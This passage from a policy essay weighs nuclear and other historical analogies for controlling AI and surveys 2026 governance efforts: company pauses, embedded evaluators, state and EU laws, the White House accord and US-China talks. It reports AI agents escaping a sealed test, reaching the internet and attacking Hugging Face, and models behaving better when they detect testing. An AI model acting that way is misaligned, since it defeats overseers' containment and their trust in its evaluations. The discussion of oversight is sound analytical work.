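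Governments have a better chance of controlling who trains the most advanced models than who uses them afterwards. Training, like uranium enrichment, requires scarce equipment. Published weights are more like the encryption program PGP, which Americans couldn't recall once people abroad had copies. Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. They borrow the idea of controlling an input but don't claim that chips and uranium are alike in every way.

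Other proposals deal with who should get chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz also reviews, borrows its name from Atoms for Peace. Under the proposal, participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and limit chip supplies to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules show that such a bargain can attract members. But Atoms for Peace also helped some countries towards a bomb, so it matters whether participants would share the chips themselves or only access to AI systems run elsewhere.

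### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. It proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because its rivals could sabotage the project.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the project succeeds, so rivals must notice it in time and be able to stop it. Suppose a state values success at 100 points, loses 40 if rivals sabotage its project and gets 0 if it doesn't try. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time and then an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, they stop it 64 per cent of the time. Trying is then worth 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 40, or about 10 points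 on average, so the threat doesn't deter the state. If both chances rise to 90 per cent, trying is worth about −13 points, so the threat does deter it.

Rivals may also misjudge how close a project is to success. They could act too late, or attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. In the nuclear false alarms, officers had satellites and radars to check whether missiles were coming. Governments would have no equally clear way to check whether a rival was close to superintelligence.

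MAIM has more in common with past attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes than with the standoff between two armed superpowers. Those attacks have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq put much more effort into its secret programme in the following years. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* calls MAIM provocative but argues that it shows the need for international governance.

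In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth compares the AI race to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The arms-race table near the beginning gave each state 2 points if both built the weapon. In chicken that outcome would be a disaster, worth perhaps 0. If a state were sure its rival would build, it would do better to hold back and get 1. But each would still prefer the other to hold back, so each has a reason to seem unwilling to stop. Which game fits AI depends partly on what leaders believe. Kluth quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that Trump does not expect a disaster for both sides.

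### The objections of 2026

In September 2026 Foreign Affairs published an article criticising the nuclear comparison. Minval carried the article in Russian, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarised it in Romanian. According to the article, AI executives often compare themselves or their products to the bomb. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the bomb to his staff and has likened himself to Szilárd. The comparison with Szilárd is not encouraging, because his efforts at secrecy achieved little.

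The article argues that people give institutions too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, when much of it was due to American pressure, cost and luck, and the most determined states built bombs anyway. The history supports most of this, though the NPT deserves some credit for reassuring countries about their neighbours.

The article also argues that AI will be harder to control, partly because the public has not seen a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. According to the article, these incidents probably won't create lasting political pressure, because they seem remote to most people and have not caused widespread harm.

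A disaster may help bring about controls, but Hiroshima did not lead to international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole and before most people had reason to think it had hurt them. Campaigners for limits on AI may therefore not need a catastrophe, although CFCs had cheaper replacements and fewer uses than AI.

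Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, focuses on who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make the final decision to release a dangerous model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons wants regulation that covers every developer, because she doesn't think the public can rely on corporate goodwill.

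The contrast is fair, but checks on a president would help little during an attack warning that lasted a few minutes. AI companies usually spend weeks or months preparing a release, so regulators would have time to examine a new model. Democratic control should therefore be easier over an AI release than over a nuclear launch.

Gibbons also compares how armed forces handle nuclear weapons with how AI companies handle their models. Armed forces guard warheads and try to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The War on the Rocks article uses an incident from July 2026 to show how hard containment can be. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, got onto the internet and attacked the AI company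 Hugging Face to obtain information they needed for the test. Unlike stored warheads, AI agents can try to escape containment. Gibbons suggests that better security is only part of the answer, and that governments may also need to delay the release of more capable models and restrict AI systems from improving themselves.

### Replies to the critics

Some contrasts between AI and nuclear technology look clearer now than they did at the time. KHK Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that in most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons, governments have disagreed about where peaceful nuclear work ends and military work begins. The paper is responding to critics who say that nuclear technology has a firm line between the two and AI does not. Governments settled on rules that enough of them would accept, even when stricter ones were available, as with the 3.67 per cent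 limit on uranium enrichment in the 2015 agreement with Iran. Negotiators could draw similar lines for AI, though they might have to revise them more often.

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, Douglas Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter argue that AI companies can change international security faster than governments can write rules. A company's decision about whether and how to release a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They therefore want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before its design becomes hard to change, and they present this as the purpose of a new initiative.

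Their argument avoids one weakness of the IAEA comparison by giving companies a direct part in negotiations that used to be among governments. But it runs into the Collingridge dilemma, because people who act early have to guess which designs will be dangerous. Bohr and the Franck Report warned of an arms race but could not persuade governments to prevent it. Early warnings have had more success when heeding them meant giving up something nobody yet had, as with mirror bacteria, whereas AI companies already have products to sell and investors to repay.

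Others reject arms control for AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which is why countries are investing so heavily in it. That potential would make limits hard to negotiate, but not impossible. Nuclear weapons also made states more powerful, and the superpowers agreed to several limits on them after each had built thousands.

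*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that countries should first learn to govern AI at home, and that this is the harder and more urgent task. A country can adopt domestic rules without other countries' agreement, and those rules would create records that inspectors could check under a later international agreement. But a government that fears falling behind its rivals may weaken its own rules, so it can't put off talks with them indefinitely.

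A more modest Cold War precedent is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) applies this idea to the new AI talks between the United States and China, which limit nothing and include no inspections. Such steps could still help in a crisis. A hotline gives a government one more way to find out that a strange event is a mistake, though it would not have prevented the false alarm of June 1980.

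### AI and four older cases

The five questions to ask of any attempt at control give different answers for AI and for the cases writers compare it with.

| | Fire | Epidemics | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What made the danger visible? | Burned streets and deaths | Sick people, then laboratory tests | Hiroshima, then fallout | Very little; spy agencies feared losing access to messages | Tests, expert warnings and some incidents, but no catastrophe |
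| Who had to agree? | City councils and national legislatures | Cities at first, later most countries | The superpowers, then most other states | The US government, but foreign programmers could ignore it | At the frontier, mainly the US, China and a few companies |
| What could the parties check? | Walls, exits and hydrants | Cases, scars and water | Declared material and missiles, but often not secret sites | Sales, but not copying | Large groups of chips, but not copied models |
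| What enforced the rule? | Fines, jail and demolition | Local penalties, with little force between states | Sanctions, loss of aid or protection, and sometimes bombing | Export licences and the threat of prosecution | National laws in some places; nothing binding between the US and China |
| What would have happened without it? | Probably more large fires | Smallpox would have gone on killing; the effect of the 1918 measures is disputed | Probably more nuclear states; the role of luck in avoiding war is unknown | Strong encryption would probably have spread sooner | Too early to know |

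## Attempts to slow and oversee AI, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

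No major company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have changed little for the company at first. GPT-4 stayed among the best public models for about a year, but companies were buying chips and preparing larger models throughout, which release dates alone would not show.

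The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 were in a stronger position because they led a small field and were asking colleagues to wait a few months. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter did not run the leading laboratories, and they were asking companies to stop their most valuable work.

### Pledges and pauses by companies

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the arms-race table near the beginning of this report, holding back while the other side builds earns the lowest score. Anthropic had promised to accept that outcome, but nobody could enforce the promise.

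Several companies stopped some work later that year after their own systems caused trouble. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

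After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped more of its work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions resemble Paul Berg's choice to call off his virus experiment in the early 1970s. The developers saw a specific danger in their work and stopped without waiting for an order. They also had a commercial reason to stop, since few customers want a program that breaks into other people's computers, so the pauses are weaker evidence that a company would hold back a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else. Like the superpowers' halt to nuclear testing in 1958, the pauses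 involved no treaty or inspections, and each company could end its pause when it chose.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for coordination in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

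The employees had more influence than the scientists behind the Franck Report, who had to make their case in secret, while AI researchers can publish their warnings or resign publicly. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about AI. The timing suggests that staff pressure mattered, though he had other reasons to write, including the summer's incidents.

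His second step could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce because such agreements usually raise prices. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Chemical companies did not have this problem with the Montreal Protocol because governments set the cuts. AI companies that want to slow down together may need a law that requires or permits it.

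### What embedded evaluators can check

Outside researchers used to test models mainly shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can study training, internal use and the company's own monitoring.

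The terms differ a great deal. The table compares METR's at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce, another evaluation group, at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records; approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests and records |
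| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | Can explain publicly what limited its work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the terms of METR's access, which were announced in October. Anthropic also uses evaluators that have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

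OpenAI named its evaluators in November. They include Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not "employee-like", the standard Altman had promised. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

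In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms clearly fall short of Altman's promise. They do fall short, but the programme still gives outsiders information they could not get before.

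A state can also refuse a particular nuclear inspector, so OpenAI's right to approve evaluators is not unusual by itself. But nuclear inspectors enter under a treaty and report to an international agency, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. AI evaluators get access through an agreement with the company. If they find something alarming, they can publish at least part of it or tell the board, but they cannot stop a training run.

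AI evaluators also have nothing as simple to measure as 8 kg of plutonium. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen records has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a case, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Models can also sometimes tell that someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result.

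Evaluators can do better at checking the company itself. They can find out whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, whether staff followed up on warnings, and whether its public safety claims match its records. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though those examiners have government authority.

The evaluators cannot examine companies or countries that have not admitted them. Even inside a company, they could miss whatever it chose not to show them, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Employees could tell them what they missed, but some may be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

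### Laws in Europe and the American states

Governments have also begun to make some of this compulsory:

- European Union: developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.
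- California: since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Crowell & Moring adds that in October the state passed laws setting up a process to validate AI auditors.
- New York: from January 2027 developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
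- Illinois: developers must have safety audits.

The size of the fine matters. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual sales would gain €100 million by breaking a rule and releasing a model a month early. A fine of about €1 million would not deter it, even if regulators were certain to catch it. The maximum European fine, €600 million, would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded one in six. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too soon to know how willing it will be to use them.

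A company can be sued as well as fined. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

States have led the country before, as Oregon did on CFC sprays and New York on factory safety. New York's factory owners threatened to leave, but an AI company cannot avoid European rules by moving if it wants European customers. A White House framework summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) would override state AI laws, but it has not been enacted. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to manage risks and undergo outside evaluations.

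### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. President Joe Biden obtained safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in August to discuss rules that officials had not made public, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

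On 29 September the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord with Trump. It has four parts:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for chemical and biological dangers.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems.
3. An outside auditor to check them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee both.

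Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement. The accord's text suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". It also leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if accreditation were required, but the question is reasonable, since Hong Kong's inspectors visited Wang Fuk Court 16 times and still missed what was wrong.

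On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the January date. These dates make the promises easier to check. The voluntary hydrant standard had no deadline, which is partly why American cities took decades to adopt it.

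The administration has not ruled out compulsion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. These tools mostly punish harm after it happens, which suits local failures better than a catastrophe.

### Washington and Beijing

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times,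 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new promise covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it could check the other's military software.

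The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel could be especially useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other and nobody knew whether a government had ordered it. It would work only if officials were willing to admit an embarrassing failure quickly, and Chinese officials hid SARS in 2003. Even willing officials might not know about a failure right away, since OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

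Neither country has agreed to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent abroad. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably "many years behind". General Groves was just as confident about the Soviet bomb, and he was wrong. Bessent may be right, but his government has an interest in believing that the restrictions work.

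### Has public opinion changed policy?

Many Americans were worried about AI well before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. That spring Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or have fewer rules so that AI developed faster. Eighty per cent chose keeping the rules, and 9 per cent chose faster development.

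Gallup asked people to accept slower progress, but did not mention China or anything they would personally have to give up. Support might be lower if it had. A survey is also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. The nuclear freeze was popular in 1982, but Reagan, who opposed it, still won easily in 1984.

Public concern has probably helped state politicians pass AI laws, and it has given companies a reason to invite outsiders in. It has had less effect on the federal government, which responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord. The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, but voters had many reasons besides AI to oppose them.

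Fallout put more direct pressure on governments than AI incidents have, because it contaminated the milk that families drank, while AI incidents still seem remote to most people. Governments also ran the nuclear tests themselves, so they could order them stopped. The tests had no customers outside government, whereas many people use AI every day. To slow AI, politicians would have to restrain companies that they also rely on for economic growth and military strength.

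### The conditions for control

Some of the conditions that helped earlier controls work now exist for AI. The danger is easier to see than it was in 2023, because AI systems have broken into real organisations. A few companies make the most advanced models, much as a few chemical companies made CFCs. But Xi has promoted open-source AI as an alternative for developing countries, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

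The United States and China both want to avoid an accident that either might mistake for an attack. That shared interest is enough to support a hotline and perhaps common testing methods, but it is much weaker than the shared interest in ending smallpox, because each government also expects to gain power from better AI. European regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and American states can sue developers, but no treaty commits the United States or China to any limit that others could enforce.

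Chips are still the most promising thing to check. The United States now uses its control over them to keep China behind. That conflicts with using them to verify an agreement, which would require both countries to open their computing centres to each other's inspectors. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, American officials will have less control over China's chip supply, and inspectors will find it harder to count all the chips.

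## Does the record show that technology can be controlled?

The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think nobody can stop a technology that brings large and immediate economic or military advantages. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. If they are right, laws and treaties can affect when such a technology arrives but not whether it does.

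### The case for inevitability

Inventors often reach the same idea separately. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out how to make aluminium by passing a current through molten minerals. Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran his in April. In 1939, different physicists separately saw the potential of fission.

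So a single inventor who gives up an idea will often achieve little. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their story is poor evidence about what a law or an agreement can do. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out ideas that people were slow to take up. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

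Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed apart. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and monumental stone buildings, although the two civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Some of the parallels are weaker than they look. For example, the essay includes the concept of zero, which Spain had learned from India by way of Arab scholars.

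The wheel is a bigger problem because people in Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, as Drago notes in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that they could have pushed handcarts, and that the Maya built long paved causeways but put no carts on them. The same invention can also have very different effects in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for an alphabet.

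### How the determinists explain the exceptions

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and dams did the same job for a similar price. Cloning is harder for them to explain, because nobody has cloned a human. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became possible. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else could replace them and several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

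Drago complains that this narrows the original claim. The essay begins by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, but by this point the claim covers only technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. He also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because its supporters can say that any technology people gave up was not important enough, or that people will build it later. The complaint is fair, but determinists could answer it by naming the decisive technologies in advance and giving dates by which someone will have built them.

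His main example of people steering technology is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when they were too expensive to compete, and both now compete with fossil fuels on price. This is good evidence that people can advance a technology, but weaker evidence that they can give one up, since world coal use set a record in 2024.

Other critics stress how much can depend on one person at a critical moment, and cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov. Popular accounts exaggerate what both men did, but the critics have found a gap in the argument. A nuclear war in 1983 would have led to a very different future, even if every invention up to then had been the same.

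The critics do not name a case in which rival powers all gave up something that would have given any of them a quick and overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible but do not discuss how much either could achieve. They finish by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and help "accelerate the inevitable". But if engineers can speed up automation by joining, they can also slow it down by working elsewhere. The critics' side also has a business interest, since Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people instead of replacing them.

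### Nuclear power in three countries

Civil nuclear power is a useful test because many countries had access to the same technology and made different decisions about it.

In the United States, utilities ordered reactors in large numbers until the early 1970s. Then electricity demand grew more slowly, interest rates rose and construction costs climbed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to a paper from Carnegie, a research institute, American hopes for nuclear power have collapsed repeatedly because of delays, cost overruns, and concerns about safety and waste. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

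In France, by contrast, the government decided in 1974, after the oil crisis and with little debate in parliament, to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear reactors. The state electricity company built more than fifty in about twenty years, mostly to a few standard designs, and they still supply around two-thirds of French electricity. China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991 and had nearly 60 by 2025, with more under construction than any other country.

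Elsewhere, voters stopped nuclear power more directly. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, estimates that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid nuclear power. Many of those deaths come from air pollution, because coal often replaces nuclear power.

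These histories are evidence against the claim that societies develop in roughly the same way whatever they decide. France and Italy are rich neighbours with few fossil fuels of their own, yet for decades France has relied on nuclear reactors while Italy has had none. But Italy's decision to go without reactors did not stop other countries from using them, and Italy even buys electricity from France, much of it nuclear.

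The determinists' answer about substitutes explains part of this. A country that burns gas instead of uranium keeps its industry and independence. But a substitute that kills thousands of people a year is not as good. Governments could accept it because the deaths were scattered and did not weaken them against their rivals. So the answer works only if "advantage" means a competitive advantage over other countries, and a technology can be very valuable to the public without providing that.

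It is also hard to say how much of the American decline was a choice. Safety rules raised costs, but so did poor management and the lack of a standard design. Countries can lose the ability to build something cheaply without deciding to give it up. France has since had similar trouble, although its government still wanted nuclear power. Its newest reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and was 12 years late.

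### The list of technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. He also includes weapons that spread radioactive dust, a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases in all, many of which still need investigating.

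He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but a weapon that was planned but never built gets little mention or leaves no public record. When historians find one, they may assume it could never have worked.

This is a good reason not to judge restraint only from famous weapons, but a list of successes has biases too. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were, so 160 cases could be a large share of them or a tiny one. Some technologies that seem to have been abandoned are also still being developed in secret. Someone making such a list in 1985 could have counted Soviet biological weapons as abandoned, when the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

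Several examples look less clear on closer inspection:

| Case | Explanation Maas gives | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered cruise missiles | Concern about risks, and treaty commitments | Russia claims to have flown one 14,000 km in 2025 |
| Firearms in Japan | A ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, lasting 250 years | Many villagers kept guns, and Japan fought few wars in this period |
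| Weather control in war | Treaties | Civilian cloud seeding continued |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Risk and cost | Long-range missiles did much of the same job |

Cloud seeding means scattering particles into clouds to make rain. According to Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, a public outcry led the US government to cut funding for cloud seeding, and by 2000 the government was spending barely $1 million a year on it. Public opposition largely ended the federal programme, but small projects still used the technique to prevent drought.

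Grace's examples are mostly useful technologies that people slowed over concerns about safety or ethics. They include fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and human cloning. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. But none had reached the market by 2025, almost twenty years after the ban ended, so the science must also have been difficult.

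AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists similar cases and tries to estimate the value of three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose, for example by reflecting sunlight) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. The group estimates that using such trials for COVID-19 would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives, and more than a trillion dollars. If that is roughly right, ethics rules held back something extremely valuable. The estimate for geoengineering, $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, is less persuasive because it is a forecast of benefits that nobody has yet given up.

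### Were these technologies worth having?

Many of the technologies on these lists may have been unprofitable or not ready, in which case people had little temptation to resist.

Maas writes, for example, that electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and that buyers then turned away because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored far less energy than petrol. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12 kilowatt-hours, and a kilogram of the lead batteries of the time stored about 0.03. Even if an early engine wasted 85 per cent of its fuel, it got about 60 times as much useful energy from a kilogram of petrol as a kilogram of battery could store. Buyers who wanted a car for touring were also partly choosing one that could go further.

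Fashion may still have mattered a little, because manufacturers would have had more reason to improve batteries if more people had bought electric cars. But the lithium-ion batteries that eventually made electric cars competitive depended on chemistry from the 1970s and 1980s. Once those batteries became cheap, electric cars came back, and by 2024 they made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. That fits the determinist view fairly well.

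The objection does not apply to every case. Challenge trials were ready to use, and reactors worked. South Korea and Taiwan wanted nuclear weapons and had the skills to make progress towards them, but American pressure stopped them. These cases are fewer than the 160 on the full list, but they are better evidence because somebody wanted the technology and could have had it.

Maas does not claim that restraining AI would be easy. He notes that past restraint was more likely when a technology would take a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies can sell each new model, several are competing, and the public worries about AI but uses it.

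His later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), rejects what he calls "epistemic and political pessimism", the belief that AI's future is too uncertain or too inevitable for people to make useful decisions now. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) welcomes this but objects that the book uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why the governments and companies that hold power would act. He adds that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the two world wars, though he accepts that the Montreal Protocol shows governments can sometimes act quickly.

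Chesterman's objection also applies to the lists of abandoned technologies. In most of the military cases, one government could cancel a project by itself. That is much easier than getting several rivals to stop together, and a list that counts both kinds of decision equally makes agreement between rivals look more common than it is.

### What studies of treaties have found

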